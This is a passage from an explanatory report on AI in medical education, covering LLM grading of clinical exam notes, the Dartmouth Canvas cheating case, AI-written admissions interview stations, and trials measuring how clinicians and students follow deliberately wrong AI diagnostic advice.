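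Mao and colleagues call the differences "nuanced and systematic", but their data hardly support "systematic". Each of the two experiments compared 30 measures, excluding the two that simply counted gendered words. At the usual significance threshold of 0.05, 60 comparisons would produce three significant differences on average even if ChatGPT had no bias. The team found four, and none appeared in both experiments. The differences were also tiny, at fewer than three words per category in a letter of about 300 words.

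The study does not rule out bias either. It could reliably detect only medium or large differences, used one model and three names, and did not test race. Each pair of prompts contained the same information, whereas real referees may describe men and women differently in their prompts. The AAMC advises giving the AI the same kinds of material for every applicant and comparing the drafts, which addresses this problem better than searching for suspicious words.

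### The Dartmouth cheating cases

In 2021, staff at Dartmouth's Geisel School of Medicine looked for cheating in remote examinations by analysing activity logs from Canvas, the website where the school posted its course materials. The case involved no AI, but it shows the risk of treating a technical signal as proof, as the school did.

The Dartmouth's *Cheating investigation embroils Geisel in controversy* traces the case to late January, when a faculty member reported Canvas activity during an online examination. The school's IT team then searched first- and second-year students' logs for the whole academic year and found nearly 40 possible cases. The school dismissed many of these at once because a professor had allowed students to consult Canvas during one examination.

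On March 16, the school accused the remaining 17 students. It sent each student the times of the activity, the names of the Canvas pages and the related test questions. Students said they had less than 48 hours to submit evidence and that most had under two minutes to speak at their hearings.

Nobody could tell from the logs whether a person had opened a page. The Electronic Frontier Foundation (EFF), a digital rights group, explained that a phone or laptop still logged in to Canvas can keep contacting the site to refresh pages while nobody is using the device. Some entries concerned material unrelated to the examination. In March, the EFF and the Foundation for Individual Rights in Education (FIRE), a civil liberties group, wrote to the school to point out that Canvas's own documentation warned against using the data "in isolation" for high-stakes analysis of single users.

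The school dropped seven of the cases. On April 16, it sanctioned the other ten students, three of whom faced expulsion and at least three suspension. The New York Times' own software review also found that devices could generate Canvas activity automatically (*Dartmouth medical school drops online cheating cases against students*, 2021). On June 9, the dean, Duane Compton, dismissed the remaining charges and apologised. He cited new information from the company that runs Canvas, according to NHPR's *Dartmouth Drops Cheating Charges Against Medical Students*.

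The school had a legitimate reason to investigate. In Becker's Hospital Review's *Dartmouth accuses 17 medical students of online cheating*, Compton said he did not want people to qualify for a medical licence without appropriate training. Some of the students may have cheated, and the school said in April that several had admitted it. However, students said administrators had advised them to confess in return for lighter penalties. Compton denied this, but if the students were right, the confessions are poor evidence.

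The search made false accusations likely. One student told The Dartmouth that the school had looked at 3,000 examinations. If so, a method that wrongly flagged 1 percent of them would have produced 30 false positives even if no one had cheated. A school that ran every application essay through a detector would face the same problem.

### Evidence and the right to reply

Dartmouth's medical school had the best evidence for checking its cheating accusations. FIRE's *Dartmouth drops cheating charges against med students, apologizes for flawed investigation* argues that full logs would have shown how each device behaved over time, and says the school withheld them. One student's case ended after a cybersecurity expert showed that the recorded activity pattern was impossible. Other students could not afford expert help, or trusted the school to resolve the matter.

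FIRE says a fair hearing requires a presumption of innocence, time to prepare, access to the evidence and an adviser. It also criticises Dartmouth for not promising students a "clear and convincing evidence" standard for finding guilt. The standard matters when the evidence is an AI detector's flag. By the earlier estimate, a GPTZero flag was right about four times in five, so a committee that asked only whether misconduct was more likely than not could find against all 123 flagged applicants, including the 24 who had written their own essays.

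Detector results and log data need support from other evidence. In Times Higher Education's *Universities overreacting to online cheating, experts warn*, Camilla Roberts, who runs the academic integrity office at Kansas State University, says that log data should form only part of a broader investigation. GradPilot reports a similar rule at the physician assistant application service, which reserves the right to use a detector but not as the sole basis for an investigation. A second detector would add little if it measured the same features of style. Earlier drafts, a document's editing history or a conversation about the essay would be more useful, although an honest applicant may not have kept any drafts.

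Applicants are in a weaker position than the Dartmouth students, who at least knew they had been accused. A school can reject an applicant because of a detector's score without ever making an accusation, which leaves the applicant no chance to respond. Before acting on a suspicion about an essay, a school should tell the applicant and ask for an explanation.

Preventing a dispute is often easier than resolving one. After the investigation, Dartmouth planned in-person examinations for the following year and considered making some open-book. It also began requiring students to log out of Canvas on all their devices before an examination, which takes almost no effort and would have prevented much of the confusion.

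## AI that writes and marks clinical examinations

Marks can be wrong even when no student cheats, and some schools now use LLMs to grade clinical examinations. At the University of Texas (UT) Southwestern Medical Center in Dallas, an LLM has marked the notes that students write after OSCE encounters since autumn 2023. According to UT Southwestern's *AI Innovations in Medical Education* (2026), the system has replaced more than 91 percent of human grading. Students now get results within days instead of weeks or months.

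UT Southwestern can hold more than 2,000 encounters in a single session. US schools have also had more responsibility for testing clinical skills since 2021, when the national licensing examination dropped its own test, Step 2 CS, according to Jamieson Lab's *Reimagining OSCE Grading and Medical Education at UT Southwestern*. The lab built the school's AI grading system and has since extended it from written notes to audio and video. Its *Scaling AI-Based OSCE Assessment Across Six UT Medical Schools* reports more than 7,000 encounters and 3,200 students. The University of Minnesota also uses AI to evaluate students' conversations with actors and the notes they write afterwards, according to AAMC's *AI medical education 5 ways schools are employing new tools*.

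### How a rubric becomes a mark

After seeing the patient, the student writes a note covering the history, the examination findings and the likely diagnoses. A marker compares it with a rubric, which lists what a good note should contain and how many points each item earns.

Software gives an LLM the rubric item, the conditions for credit and the student's note, and prompts it for a mark and the words that support it. UT Southwestern uses a zero-shot method, meaning the model is not trained on notes that people have already marked, so faculty can change the examination by writing a new rubric. Jamieson Lab's *MAPLES Walkthrough* shows how they upload the rubric to a platform called MAPLES, run the marking, review the evidence the LLM has cited and export the results.

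Small details in the prompt affect the marks. *Scoring with Rubrics*, a guide to marking OSCE notes with LLMs, recommends splitting a long rubric into sections and checking the arithmetic, because earlier models often added up points wrongly. Its sample rubric also includes an instruction to give no score to a note about the wrong condition. Otherwise, a student could submit the same note at every station and collect points for phrases such as "normal vital signs".

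Suppose a rubric gives one point for recording that the patient has a nocturnal cough. The marks below are invented.

| Student's sentence | LLM | Physician | Where they can differ |
|---|---|---|---|
| "He wakes up at night coughing." | 1 | 1 | A tired physician scanning for the word "nocturnal" may give 0. |
| "He has a cough and is sleeping badly." | 1 | 0 | The LLM may connect two findings that the student did not connect. |
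| "No cough at night." | 0 | 0 | The LLM may give a point because the student mentioned the topic. |

LLMs are good at recognising different wordings of the same idea, so they should have little trouble with the first sentence. Human markers are less consistent. Tama Thé, a fellow at the National Board of Medical Examiners (NBME), says in its *Research fellows tap technology break down barriers and fuel learning* that a marker's assessments look different after 10, 20 or 30 notes.

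The sentence about sleeping badly is harder to mark because physicians might also disagree about it. If the rubric required the note to say that the cough occurs at night, both markers should withhold the point. Some apparent LLM errors come from gaps in the rubric, which faculty can fix before the examination.

### From the 2024 results to the current system

*Assessing the ability of a large language model* reported an early test in which ChatGPT 3.5 made 86 percent fewer errors in scoring students' notes than standardized patients, the actors who play patients and sometimes also mark the notes. *Rubrics to Prompts* (2024), by Andrew Jamieson and colleagues, then described the first version of UT Southwestern's marking system, which agreed with human markers on up to 89.7 percent of items, with a Cohen's kappa of 0.79.

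Kappa corrects for the agreement two markers would reach by chance. If they agree on a share *p*ₒ of items and would agree on *p*ₑ by chance, kappa is (*p*ₒ − *p*ₑ) / (1 − *p*ₑ). It is 1 for perfect agreement and 0 for agreement no better than chance. The 2024 figures imply that chance alone would have produced agreement on about 51 percent of items.

An AI marker can agree with human evaluators on a high percentage of items but have a much lower kappa, which corrects for chance agreement. *Benefits of Chain-of-Thought Prompting for Clinical Record Rubric Evaluation* (Nogales, Denizon and colleagues, 2026) tested LLMs on medical records that students had written in Spanish. When Claude 3.5 wrote out its reasoning before marking, it matched the human evaluators on 85 percent of items. It found 94.2 percent of the positive items but only 59.5 percent of the negative ones, which implies a kappa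 of only about 0.58. If a positive item is one that earned credit, Claude also gave credit for about 40 percent of the items that the evaluators had marked as missing, so a student who relied on its marks would often not learn what they had left out.

UT Southwestern's recent results are stronger. *OASIS* (2026), a paper on the current system, reports 93 to 96 percent agreement on individual items, not corrected for chance. In one recent deployment, kappa was 0.830 between the AI and human markers, compared with 0.732 between human markers.

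If the software makes fewer mistakes than human markers, that would explain why they agree with it more than with each other. Suppose that half of all items deserve credit, and that each marker errs equally in both directions and independently of the others. If people mark a share *h* of items correctly and the AI a share *a*, kappa between two people is (2*h* − 1)², and kappa between the AI and a person is (2*a* − 1)(2*h* − 1). Under these assumptions, the published figures would mean that people mark about 93 percent of items correctly and the AI about 98.5 percent.

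That conclusion depends heavily on the errors being independent. If an LLM and a physician both accept "sleeping badly" as a nocturnal cough, they agree, but both may be wrong. Automation bias also tends to raise agreement when people see the AI's mark before giving their own. In routine use, UT Southwestern's reviewers accept marks in bulk and override selected ones, so their decisions would be a poor test of accuracy. For a proper comparison, people need to mark the notes without seeing the AI's output.

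The comparison also rests on narrower evidence than the lab's publicity suggests. Jamieson Lab's *UTSW Pilot Surpasses 7,000 AI-Graded Encounters* attributes the finding that AI exceeds human agreement to papers in *NEJM AI* and *JMIR AI*. *OASIS* traces the two kappas to a single companion study of one deployment, and warns against treating its figures as a universal benchmark. Jamieson and other UT Southwestern researchers published a study of 500 OSCE videos in *JMIR AI*, but it tested whether AI could find the physical examination in a recording, not whether it could mark it.

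### Agreement, reliability and validity

Agreement shows whether the AI gives the same marks as people. Reliability is the consistency of the marks, for example whether a marker gives the same answer the same score twice. Consistency alone is not a reason to trust a mark, because a program that failed every student would be perfectly reliable. *Use of Large Language Models for Automated Short-Answer Question Grading* measured both agreement and reliability at Sorbonne University in Paris. Three doctors marked students' short answers twice, three months apart, and six LLMs also marked them twice. The human standard was the score that at least two of the doctors had given.

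Marks are valid if they support the conclusion the school wants to draw from them, such as that a student can assess a patient safely. A student could record every item on a checklist without understanding how the findings fit together. *Scoring with Rubrics* acknowledges that it is hard to make strong claims about clinical reasoning from a list of separate elements.

A holistic rubric comes closer. In one example, the marker judges whether the student gathered information with particular diagnoses in mind, and rates the performance as minimal, partial or complete. But such judgements depend on expertise, and experts can reasonably disagree about borderline cases. The guide suggests giving the LLM examples of each level, but warns that its marking may still not match an expert's.

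Tests show that AI's accuracy in marking communication skills depends heavily on the type of question. Shakur, Holcomb and colleagues (2024), in *Large Language Models for Medical OSCE Assessment*, used transcripts of 2,027 OSCE videos to mark a single yes-or-no item, whether the student had summarised the patient's history, and reached a kappa of 0.88. *Benchmarking Generative AI for Scoring Medical Student Interviews* (2025) instead used a rating scale for interview skills. Across 10 cases with 174 expert scores, the models matched the expert rating exactly 27 to 44 percent of the time and came within one point 67 to 87 percent of the time. Random guesses on a five-point scale would be exactly right 20 percent of the time, and within one point 52 percent of the time if the true ratings were evenly spread. Newer models may well do better, but accuracy on checklist items is weak evidence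 that a model can rate empathy or rapport.

Research on the validity of AI assessment has lagged behind its use. Zhao, Wang and Xie found in *The digital transformation of clinical teaching* (2026) that most studies of AI assessment took place in controlled or simulated settings, and few followed trainees over time. UT Southwestern wrote in 2026 that it would begin "the hard work of validating these methods", although its AI marks already counted towards students' grades.

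### Which marks people check

Jamieson Lab has given two accounts of how marks are chosen for human review. Its *About the Project* describes mandatory review of the roughly 20 percent of marks in which the AI has least confidence. Its *SAIL 2026* describes giving priority to lower-performing students and sending large disagreements between AI and human markers to faculty. The school may use both methods, or may have switched from one to the other.

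Checking low scores protects students from failing because of a software error. It does much less to catch weak students whom the AI has marked too generously, an error that matters to their future patients. Checking the marks with the lowest AI confidence helps only if confidence tends to be lower when the marks are wrong. A school could test both methods by having physicians mark a random sample of the accepted notes without seeing the AI's scores.

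Marks near the pass mark most need checking. Suppose a note is marked on 20 one-point items, the pass mark is 14, and the marker gets each item wrong 5 percent of the time, independently. A student who deserves exactly 14 has about a 41 percent chance of failing. One who deserves 13 has about a 17 percent chance of passing, while one who deserves 18 has less than a 1 in 500 chance of failing. A human marker with the same error rate would do no better. Real OSCEs combine several stations, so some errors cancel out, but borderline students can still get the wrong result even when agreement on items is high.

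### Practice feedback and pass-or-fail decisions

UT Southwestern uses AI marks both for practice feedback and for examinations that count. Practice marks can be much less accurate, because a student who disagrees with a comment can ask a teacher or ignore it. Students also get the feedback quickly, while they still remember the encounter well. Practice tools with automated feedback may raise OSCE scores slightly, as in a trial summarised by 2 Minute Medicine (2026). In examinations that count, a wrong fail can delay a student's progress, and a wrong pass can send an unprepared student to the wards.

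Practice work can become part of an assessment after a student has done it. James Willig, an associate dean at UT Southwestern, says the school no longer has to wait for a poor grade to see that a student needs help, because it can compare each student's development with that of their peers. Early help benefits students, but if those comparisons later influence a grade or a reference, unchecked practice marks will have counted towards an assessment. The school should tell students beforehand which marks can count and who will see them.

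### Bias in machine marks and human evaluations

UT Southwestern's headline figures combine all students, so they cannot show whether the AI is equally accurate for women and men, for different ethnic groups, or for native and non-native English speakers. There are plausible reasons to expect such differences, but direct evidence on them seems scarce.

An LLM that marks only a typed note can do so without the student's name, appearance or accent, which removes some routes for prejudice. Non-native speakers could still lose points for unusual phrasing, which can also count against them with AI detectors. With audio, if software mistranscribes a student's accented speech, the student may not get a point for something they said because it is missing from the transcript the LLM marks. Video also shows the student's appearance.

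Schools can check for these problems the way Joe Collier did at St George's, where changing only an applicant's sex and ethnic label changed the score. Staff could reword a note without altering its clinical content, or have actors with different accents read the same script, and compare the marks. They should also compare the AI's error rates between groups of real students, judging errors against marks from several physicians who don't see the students' names.

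Human evaluations are not neutral either. Fletcher, Carter and colleagues (2025), in *Language Differences by Race in the Narrative Section*, analysed 2,288 standardized letters that supervisors wrote for emergency medicine applicants. Words such as "caring" or "kind" appeared in 24.9 percent of letters for Black applicants and 16.9 percent of letters for white applicants. After adjustment for test scores, type of school and other differences, the odds were 1.61 times as high for Black applicants (95 percent confidence interval 1.10 to 2.36). Fletcher and colleagues worry that praise for compassion can take the place of praise for competence.

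More reassuringly, they found no racial differences in words about ability, achievement, initiative, hard work or outstanding performance. They made three comparisons with white applicants in each of six categories, so one significant result in 18 tests could easily arise by chance, but earlier studies had found similar patterns. Letters for women were more likely than those for men to contain words about ability and outstanding performance.

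Evidence on gender is also mixed elsewhere. *The Role of Natural Language Processing in Graduate Medical Education* (Janumpally, 2025) reviews one study that found gender bias in 611 recommendation letters for surgery and another that found fewer gender differences than expected in 3,864 evaluations of internal medicine residents.

These letters and evaluations describe a person in the writer's own words, which leaves more room for stereotypes than a checklist that gives a point for recording a cough. Bias in such writing is therefore weak evidence that replacing human checklist markers with an LLM makes grading fairer. To show that it does, a school would need to compare human and LLM marking of the same notes.

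### Appeals against a machine's mark

Medical students interviewed for *Generative artificial intelligence is going to grade my exam* expected AI to make grading faster and more standardized. They also worried that it might make errors or miss the nuance that clinical reasoning requires, and they wanted human oversight and transparency.

To challenge a mark, a student needs to see the rubric item, the conditions for credit and the passage the AI relied on. The AI can easily quote the relevant sentence when it has awarded a point, but there may be nothing to quote when it has withheld one, so the student has to find the sentence it missed. An LLM can also write a convincing justification that does not reflect how it produced the mark, so whoever hears the appeal should read the student's note.

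Jamieson Lab says its system logs the rubric version, model settings and confidence score for every decision, which should help staff trace an error. If a mark is disputed, running the same model again may well repeat the mistake, so a person who has not seen the original mark should decide.

Some universities, particularly in Britain, do not accept appeals that merely dispute an examiner's academic judgement. That rule is hard to apply to a note that no examiner has read. One could reply that faculty exercised their judgement when they wrote the rubric, and that the LLM only applied it, as a scanner applies the answer key to a multiple-choice test. This argument is fairly persuasive for the nocturnal cough, but much less so when the LLM decides whether a student's reasoning was partial or complete.

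One advantage of machine marking is that if an appeal shows the LLM misread a common phrase, the school can correct the prompt and re-mark every note with little effort, including those of students who never complained. Appeals alone would not reveal points the LLM should not have awarded, because students have no reason to report them.

Jamieson Lab says faculty retain final authority over grades. That authority means little when faculty accept marks in bulk, unless someone has the time and duty to check samples. The school should answer to the student for a wrong mark, since it chose the system and issued the grade. Internally, it can work out whether an unclear rubric or a software fault caused the error. Finding the cause will be harder if the system spreads to the six UT medical schools in a $300,000 project, which began in March 2026 and is still in its planning phase. The schools would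 share a platform but customise their own rubrics, so before students receive their grades, the schools need to agree who investigates errors.

### Interview stations written by AI

Monash University's medical school in Australia selected its 2025 intake using a multiple mini interview, a series of short interviews, called stations, on subjects such as empathy and ethical reasoning. AI wrote 17 of the stations, and the other 39 were existing ones. *AI-Generated Multiple Mini Interview (MMI) Stations for Medical School Admissions* (Hamila, Birchill and colleagues, 2026) compared the two sets.

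The team gave Claude 3.5 Sonnet a source document and asked for a scenario, background for the interviewer, and five questions with notes on what an excellent answer should contain. Two faculty members independently reviewed each station for clarity, relevance and possible bias, and two senior academics had to agree before the school used it. The study therefore tested AI drafts that experts had edited. *Large language model-generated versus teacher-written objective structured clinical examination stations* (Szychowiak, Wong-So and colleagues, 2026), a smaller study of ready-to-use OSCE stations, used a blinded comparison, which prevents an assessor's opinion of AI from affecting the ratings.

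At Monash, 824 applicants completed 4,897 station interviews, about six each. One trained interviewer at each station scored each of the five answers from 0 to 4. Hamila and colleagues used Cronbach's alpha to measure how consistent those five scores were with one another. For *k* questions, alpha is *k* / (*k* − 1) × (1 − the sum of the questions' variances / the variance of the total score). It approaches 1 when applicants who do well on one question also do well on the others.

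| | AI-written stations | Existing stations |
|---|---|---|
| Number | 17 | 39 |
| Average alpha | 0.82 | 0.81 |
| Alpha of 0.85 or more | 7 (41 percent) | 13 (33 percent) |
| Alpha below 0.75 | 1 (6 percent) | 5 (13 percent) |
| Average of the stations' mean scores, out of 20 | 14.7 | 15.3 |

The difference in average alpha was not statistically significant (*P* = 0.91). A rough 95 percent interval for the difference, calculated from the published averages and spreads, runs from −0.03 to +0.05, so a large gap is unlikely. The higher share of AI-written stations in the top category could easily be due to chance.

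Alpha cannot show whether a second interviewer would have given the same scores. A single interviewer scored all five answers, so a good first impression could have raised every score and increased alpha without making the interview any fairer. Hamila and colleagues did not examine agreement between interviewers or compare how applicants of different sexes, ethnicities or language backgrounds performed on the two types of station.

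The stations also varied widely in difficulty. Average scores at the three AI-written advocacy stations were 11.2, 14.5 and 17.3 out of 20, although fewer than 50 applicants took the easiest. Averages at existing advocacy stations ranged from 12.6 to 16.1. Monash assigned stations at random, which prevents deliberate favouritism but does not help an applicant who draws a hard one. Hamila and colleagues do not mention adjusting for difficulty. Schools could pilot new stations before using them for selection, or compare each applicant's score with others' scores at the same station.

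## Doctors and students who receive wrong AI advice

An AI error in a grade or an interview score harms the student, but a wrong diagnosis from an AI system puts the patient at risk. The patient's main protection is a doctor or student who notices the mistake. Researchers have deliberately given doctors and students wrong advice to test whether they notice it.

### The trial in Pakistan

*Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians* (Qazi et al., 2025) reports a study of 44 registered physicians from several medical institutions in Pakistan. All had completed 20 hours of training on what LLMs can do, how to write prompts and how to evaluate the output critically. Each physician had 75 minutes to diagnose six written cases and could consult ordinary reference sources and an optional recommendation from ChatGPT-4o.

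The researchers randomly assigned 22 physicians to see ChatGPT's unaltered recommendations. The other 22 had access to recommendations with deliberate errors in three of the six cases. Three physicians then scored the answers without knowing which group each came from.

The trial's registration, *Trust or Verify?* (2025), sets out the scoring. For each case, participants name three possible diagnoses, list findings for and against them, choose a top diagnosis and propose up to three next steps. A plausible diagnosis earns one point. The findings, the top diagnosis and each next step earn up to two points.

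| | Sound advice | Wrong advice in three cases | Adjusted difference (95 percent confidence interval) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Diagnostic reasoning score | 84.9 percent | 73.3 percent | −14.0 points (−19.7 to −8.3) |
| Top diagnosis | 90.5 percent | 76.1 percent | −18.3 points (−26.6 to −10.0) |

These averages understate the effect of a wrong recommendation, because half of the second group's cases came with sound advice. If the groups did equally well on those cases, the gap on the cases with flawed advice was about 28 points for reasoning and 36.6 for the top diagnosis. NEJM Clinician reports that about 70 percent of participants in both groups consulted ChatGPT. If the errors affected only the participants who consulted it, the top-diagnosis gap for them was about 52 points (36.6 / 0.7).

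The trial had no group without AI, so some of the gap may be help that the second group missed, since the first group received good advice on all six cases. There was also no untrained group, so the trial shows that 20 hours of training did not prevent the problem, but not whether it reduced it. The sample was small, and a physician with a real patient could have asked another question or repeated an examination.

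### How a wrong suggestion displaces a right one

In an invented case, a 62-year-old man with high blood pressure has sudden, severe chest pain that spreads to his back. His systolic blood pressure is 170 in the right arm and 130 in the left, and a blood test shows slight damage to the heart muscle. The physician suspects aortic dissection, a tear in the wall of the body's main artery, because the pain was sudden and the blood pressure differs between the arms. A scan would confirm or rule out dissection.

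The physician then opens a recommendation that contains a deliberate error. It lists a heart attack as the most likely diagnosis, citing the man's age, blood pressure, chest pain and blood test. These details are accurate, but the recommendation leaves out the difference in blood pressure between his arms. The physician rereads the case with a heart attack in mind, decides that one of the pressure readings was probably a mistake, and moves dissection to second place. Instead of a scan, the physician now plans to give drugs that prevent clotting, which can kill a patient with a torn artery.

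Suppose the assessors score the findings separately for each diagnosis, so that a perfect answer earns 23 points, and the physician's first answer would have earned all of them. The revised answer loses two points for missing the evidence against a heart attack, two for omitting the scan and one for the top diagnosis, which leaves 18 out of 23, or 78 percent. A physician can therefore get a respectable reasoning score while making a dangerous decision.

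Qazi and colleagues compared final answers, so their results do not show how often a physician started with the right diagnosis and then abandoned it. *Large language models improve physician accuracy but lead to false reliance* (Chanda, Wies and colleagues, 2026) recorded physicians' answers before and after they saw AI advice. The study gave 46 physicians in dermatology, only three of them residents, 16 questions each. They answered alone, then saw an answer from CORA, an LLM-based system that searches medical sources and cites them. After judging whether the citations supported CORA's answer, they could change their own.

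In 48 of the 736 decisions, the physician was right at first and CORA was wrong. Physicians gave up the right answer in 17 of these cases. They kept it in 23 of the 25 cases where no citation seemed to support CORA's answer, but in only 8 of the 23 where at least one did. The researchers did not assign convincing citations at random, so harder questions may explain part of the difference.

### Trials with students and residents

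In *Impact of AI misinformation on diagnostic accuracy and confidence calibration*, Teng, Tan and colleagues (2026) tested 111 medical students who had not yet begun their main clinical placements. The students answered 25 multiple-choice questions in the style of the US licensing examination. The researchers randomly gave a third of the students no explanation, a third correct AI explanations and a third misleading ones. The misleading explanations often used true premises to support a false conclusion. Solan (2026) reports the results in *Study: AI misinformation 'significantly' lowers diagnostic accuracy*.

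| | No explanation | Correct explanation | Misleading explanation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Correct answers | 21 percent | 23 percent | 9 percent |
| Wrong answers that matched the option the misleading explanation promoted | 25 percent | 30 percent | 70 percent |
| Average confidence on a 3-point scale | 1.42 | 1.90 | 1.92 |

Students who read misleading explanations chose the wrong option those explanations promoted in about 64 percent of all their answers (70 percent of the 91 percent that were wrong), compared with about 20 percent for students who read no explanation. Those who read misleading explanations were also about as confident when they were wrong as when they were right.

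However, licensing questions often have five options, and guessing among five would score 20 percent on average. The students without explanations scored barely higher. Most of them probably had no correct answer in mind to begin with, so the trial mainly shows that a plausible explanation can influence a guess. That still matters for a student who asks a chatbot about an unfamiliar disease, but it is less relevant to students who know enough to form their own view.

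Hayden, Blanco and colleagues (2026), in *Diagnostic reasoning with and without AI*, gave 185 second-year students a lecture on AI's limitations and then a case to diagnose. The students ranked possible diagnoses before and after using a chatbot. Sixty-five became more accurate, 26 less accurate, and 94 did not change. Students with the lowest initial scores improved most. The study had no comparison group, so nobody can tell how many would have improved just by thinking about the case again.

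Both the students who got worse and those who improved rated the chatbot as more influential than did those whose accuracy stayed the same. Hayden and colleagues interpret this as a sign that students could not reliably tell helpful from harmful influence. The ratings are weak evidence of that, because anyone who changes an answer after using a chatbot is likely to call it influential. The fact that 26 students got worse is better evidence of a problem.

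There is less evidence on residents. In *The Impact of Artificial Intelligence on BI-RADS Classification and Diagnostic Confidence*, radiology residents read mammograms and then reassessed them with AI. They changed their classification in 9.7 percent of readings and their confidence in 19.2 percent, usually becoming more confident. This study also lacked a group that reassessed the mammograms without AI.

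### Beginners and experienced clinicians

Studies that compare levels of experience mostly find that beginners are more vulnerable to wrong advice.

| Task | Measure | Less experienced | More experienced |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mammograms | Correct ratings when the advice was wrong | 19.8 percent (inexperienced radiologists) | 45.5 percent (very experienced radiologists) |
| Ear infections | Automation bias index, where more than 1 means AI misled people | 1.4 (medical students) | 0.9 (physicians with 11 or more years' experience) |
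| Radiography | Change in accuracy after wrong advice | −9.6 percent (students) | −4.8 percent (all participants, including students) |

The mammogram figures come only from qualified radiologists. The review *Augmentation or erosion?* describes how the experiment gave 27 radiologists ten correct suggestions to build trust, then 40 more, 12 of which were wrong. The very experienced radiologists did better than the others, but their accuracy still fell from 82.3 percent to 45.5 percent when the suggestion was wrong.

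Students sometimes reject correct AI advice as well as accept wrong advice. In the ear infection study, *Diagnostic accuracy of otitis media with and without a fictitious AI support*, they also scored worst on a measure of sticking to a wrong diagnosis when the AI was right, so they seem to have had trouble telling good advice from bad. In the radiography study, *The impact of AI feedback on the accuracy of diagnosis*, students gained about as much from correct advice as participants overall (13.0 and 13.4 percent) but lost twice as much from wrong advice.

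In the largest comparison, *Explainable AI as a Double-Edged Sword in Dermatology*, Xu, Hu and colleagues (2025) asked 153 primary care physicians and 320 medical students to diagnose skin conditions from photographs, with help from an AI system that was right about 79 percent of the time. According to Columbia DBMI's *The Persuasively Misinformed Patient*, the students deferred to wrong advice noticeably more than the experienced physicians.

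Xu and colleagues describe the physicians as resilient because their accuracy held up when the AI was wrong. But the task was so hard that, without AI, the physicians' first choice was right only 11.5 percent of the time, so there were few correct answers for wrong advice to change. With AI, the figure rose by 21.5 percentage points to about 33 percent. This was still far below the AI's own accuracy, so the physicians evidently passed over a lot of good advice as well.

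### Warnings, explanations and timing

Warnings are easy to give, but the evidence that they work is mixed. *Warning people about the risk of AI error* found that warnings reduced the bias people acquired from an AI system. Its participants were 175 university students who classified coloured cells as signs of an invented disease, a task that needs no medical knowledge. *Facilitating Trust Calibration in Artificial Intelligence–Driven Diagnostic Decision Support Systems* tested physicians and asked some of them to consider how far to trust the AI. They were no more accurate than the others, and they overestimated the AI's accuracy by about 30 percent. Asking people to judge a tool's reliability is unlikely to help much if they don't know how often it is wrong.

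Explanations may help or harm, depending on what they let the reader check. *Local Deployment of Open-Weight Language Models in Dermatology* cites a randomised study in which systematically biased AI predictions lowered clinicians' accuracy by 11.3 percent. *AI Consilium* (2026), discussing the same study, notes that adding images to explain the predictions did not remove the harm. By contrast, *The effect of medical explanations from large language models on diagnostic accuracy* found that radiologists did best when GPT-4 set out its reasoning step by step, a format that at least gives specialists reasoning they can dispute.

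In the study by Xu and colleagues, physicians gained 25.8 percentage points from the AI's prediction alone and 17.7 from a prediction with an LLM explanation. Digital Health Insights' *When AI explains itself, does it help or hurt clinical decision-making?* (2026) reports that this difference was not statistically significant. The explanations brought physicians' confidence closer to their accuracy, but had the opposite effect on members of the public when the AI was wrong. Students may not respond as the physicians did.

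Another option is to show the AI's confidence. The simplest display that Xu and colleagues tested included a confidence figure, but the experiment did not isolate its effect. The CORA results suggest that any such signal, even a fairly good one, can lend support to wrong answers. Among 192 questions that three physicians rated, CORA was right 92.9 percent of the time when a citation seemed to support its answer and 65.8 percent when none did, so physicians were right to take citations seriously. But most answers had a citation that seemed to support them, including 11 of CORA's roughly 24 errors, and physicians found those errors the hardest to resist.

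The timing of AI advice also matters. Xu and colleagues had some participants diagnose first and others see the AI's suggestion first. When the AI was wrong, both physicians and members of the public did worse if they had seen its suggestion first. Zewe, in *The benefits of medical AI assistance vary based on user expertise*, reports that the researchers proposed having users commit to a diagnosis before the AI suggests other possibilities. *When AI Becomes the First Consultant* recommends the same order for students but describes the idea as conceptual and untested.

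Forming an answer before seeing the AI's does not fully protect against wrong advice. The dermatology physicians in the CORA study all wrote down their answers first, and they still abandoned 17 correct ones. Answering first may also become impractical with newer tools. *Real-Time Artificial Intelligence Diagnostic Copilot in Simulated Primary Care Consultations* tested a system that makes suggestions while the physician is still questioning the patient, which leaves little time to form an independent view.

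### How much good advice helps

The case for AI advice has become stronger since 2024. In *Large Language Model Influence on Diagnostic Reasoning*, Goh, Gallo and colleagues (2024) tested whether access to an LLM improved the diagnoses of 50 physicians, 24 of them residents. *Perspectives on the Limits and Clinical Alignment of Medical AI* reports that physicians with access to the LLM had a median score of 76 percent, compared with 74 percent for those using conventional resources, which was not a significant difference. The LLM alone scored 16 percentage points higher than the conventional group.

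A second trial, of 67 attending physicians and 25 residents, had a more positive result. NEJM Clinician reports that those randomised to use GPT-4 made significantly better decisions about patients' care across five complex cases. In a 2026 trial by Everett and colleagues, summarised in *AI Consilium*, AI improved diagnosis whether it gave the first opinion or the second. Physicians working with AI still did not do clearly better than the AI alone.

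Models have also improved. Medical Economics describes a test in which OpenAI's o3, which is no longer among the strongest models, put the correct diagnosis first in 60 percent of 377 complex cases. Twenty internal medicine physicians, tested on 302 of those cases, did so in 15.9 percent.

The CORA study used a relatively small LLM in its test with physicians. With CORA's help, physicians corrected 110 wrong answers but changed 23 right answers to wrong ones, and their accuracy rose from 70.8 to 82.6 percent. The published counts imply that CORA itself was right in about 87.5 percent of the decisions, so the physicians would have done better by accepting all its answers than they did by using their judgement.

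Nearly all of this evidence comes from written cases or images. *An LLM chatbot to facilitate primary-to-specialist care transitions* looked for overreliance in a trial with real patients and found no detectable difference between the notes of physicians who received the chatbot's assessments and those who did not. This is some evidence that physicians did not copy the assessments wholesale, but they may have paid the chatbot little attention, and the result does not show what they did when it was wrong.

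### Why rare errors are harder to catch

Suppose a clinician working alone is right in 80 percent of cases, and the clinician's errors are independent of the model's. The table shows what happens in 1,000 cases with each of two models, one right 80 percent of the time and the other 98 percent.

| | 80 percent model | 98 percent model |
|---|---|---|
| Model right, clinician wrong | 160 | 196 |
| Clinician right, model wrong | 160 | 16 |
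| Both wrong | 40 | 4 |

When only one of the clinician and the model is right, the clinician is right half the time with the weaker model but only 7.5 percent of the time with the stronger one (16 of 212 cases). A clinician who knows this and has no other information should usually accept the stronger model's answer, although this means accepting a wrong answer in the 16 cases where the clinician was right.

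Patients are still much better off with the stronger model, even though its errors are harder to catch. A clinician who always followed it would make 20 errors, compared with 200 when working alone.

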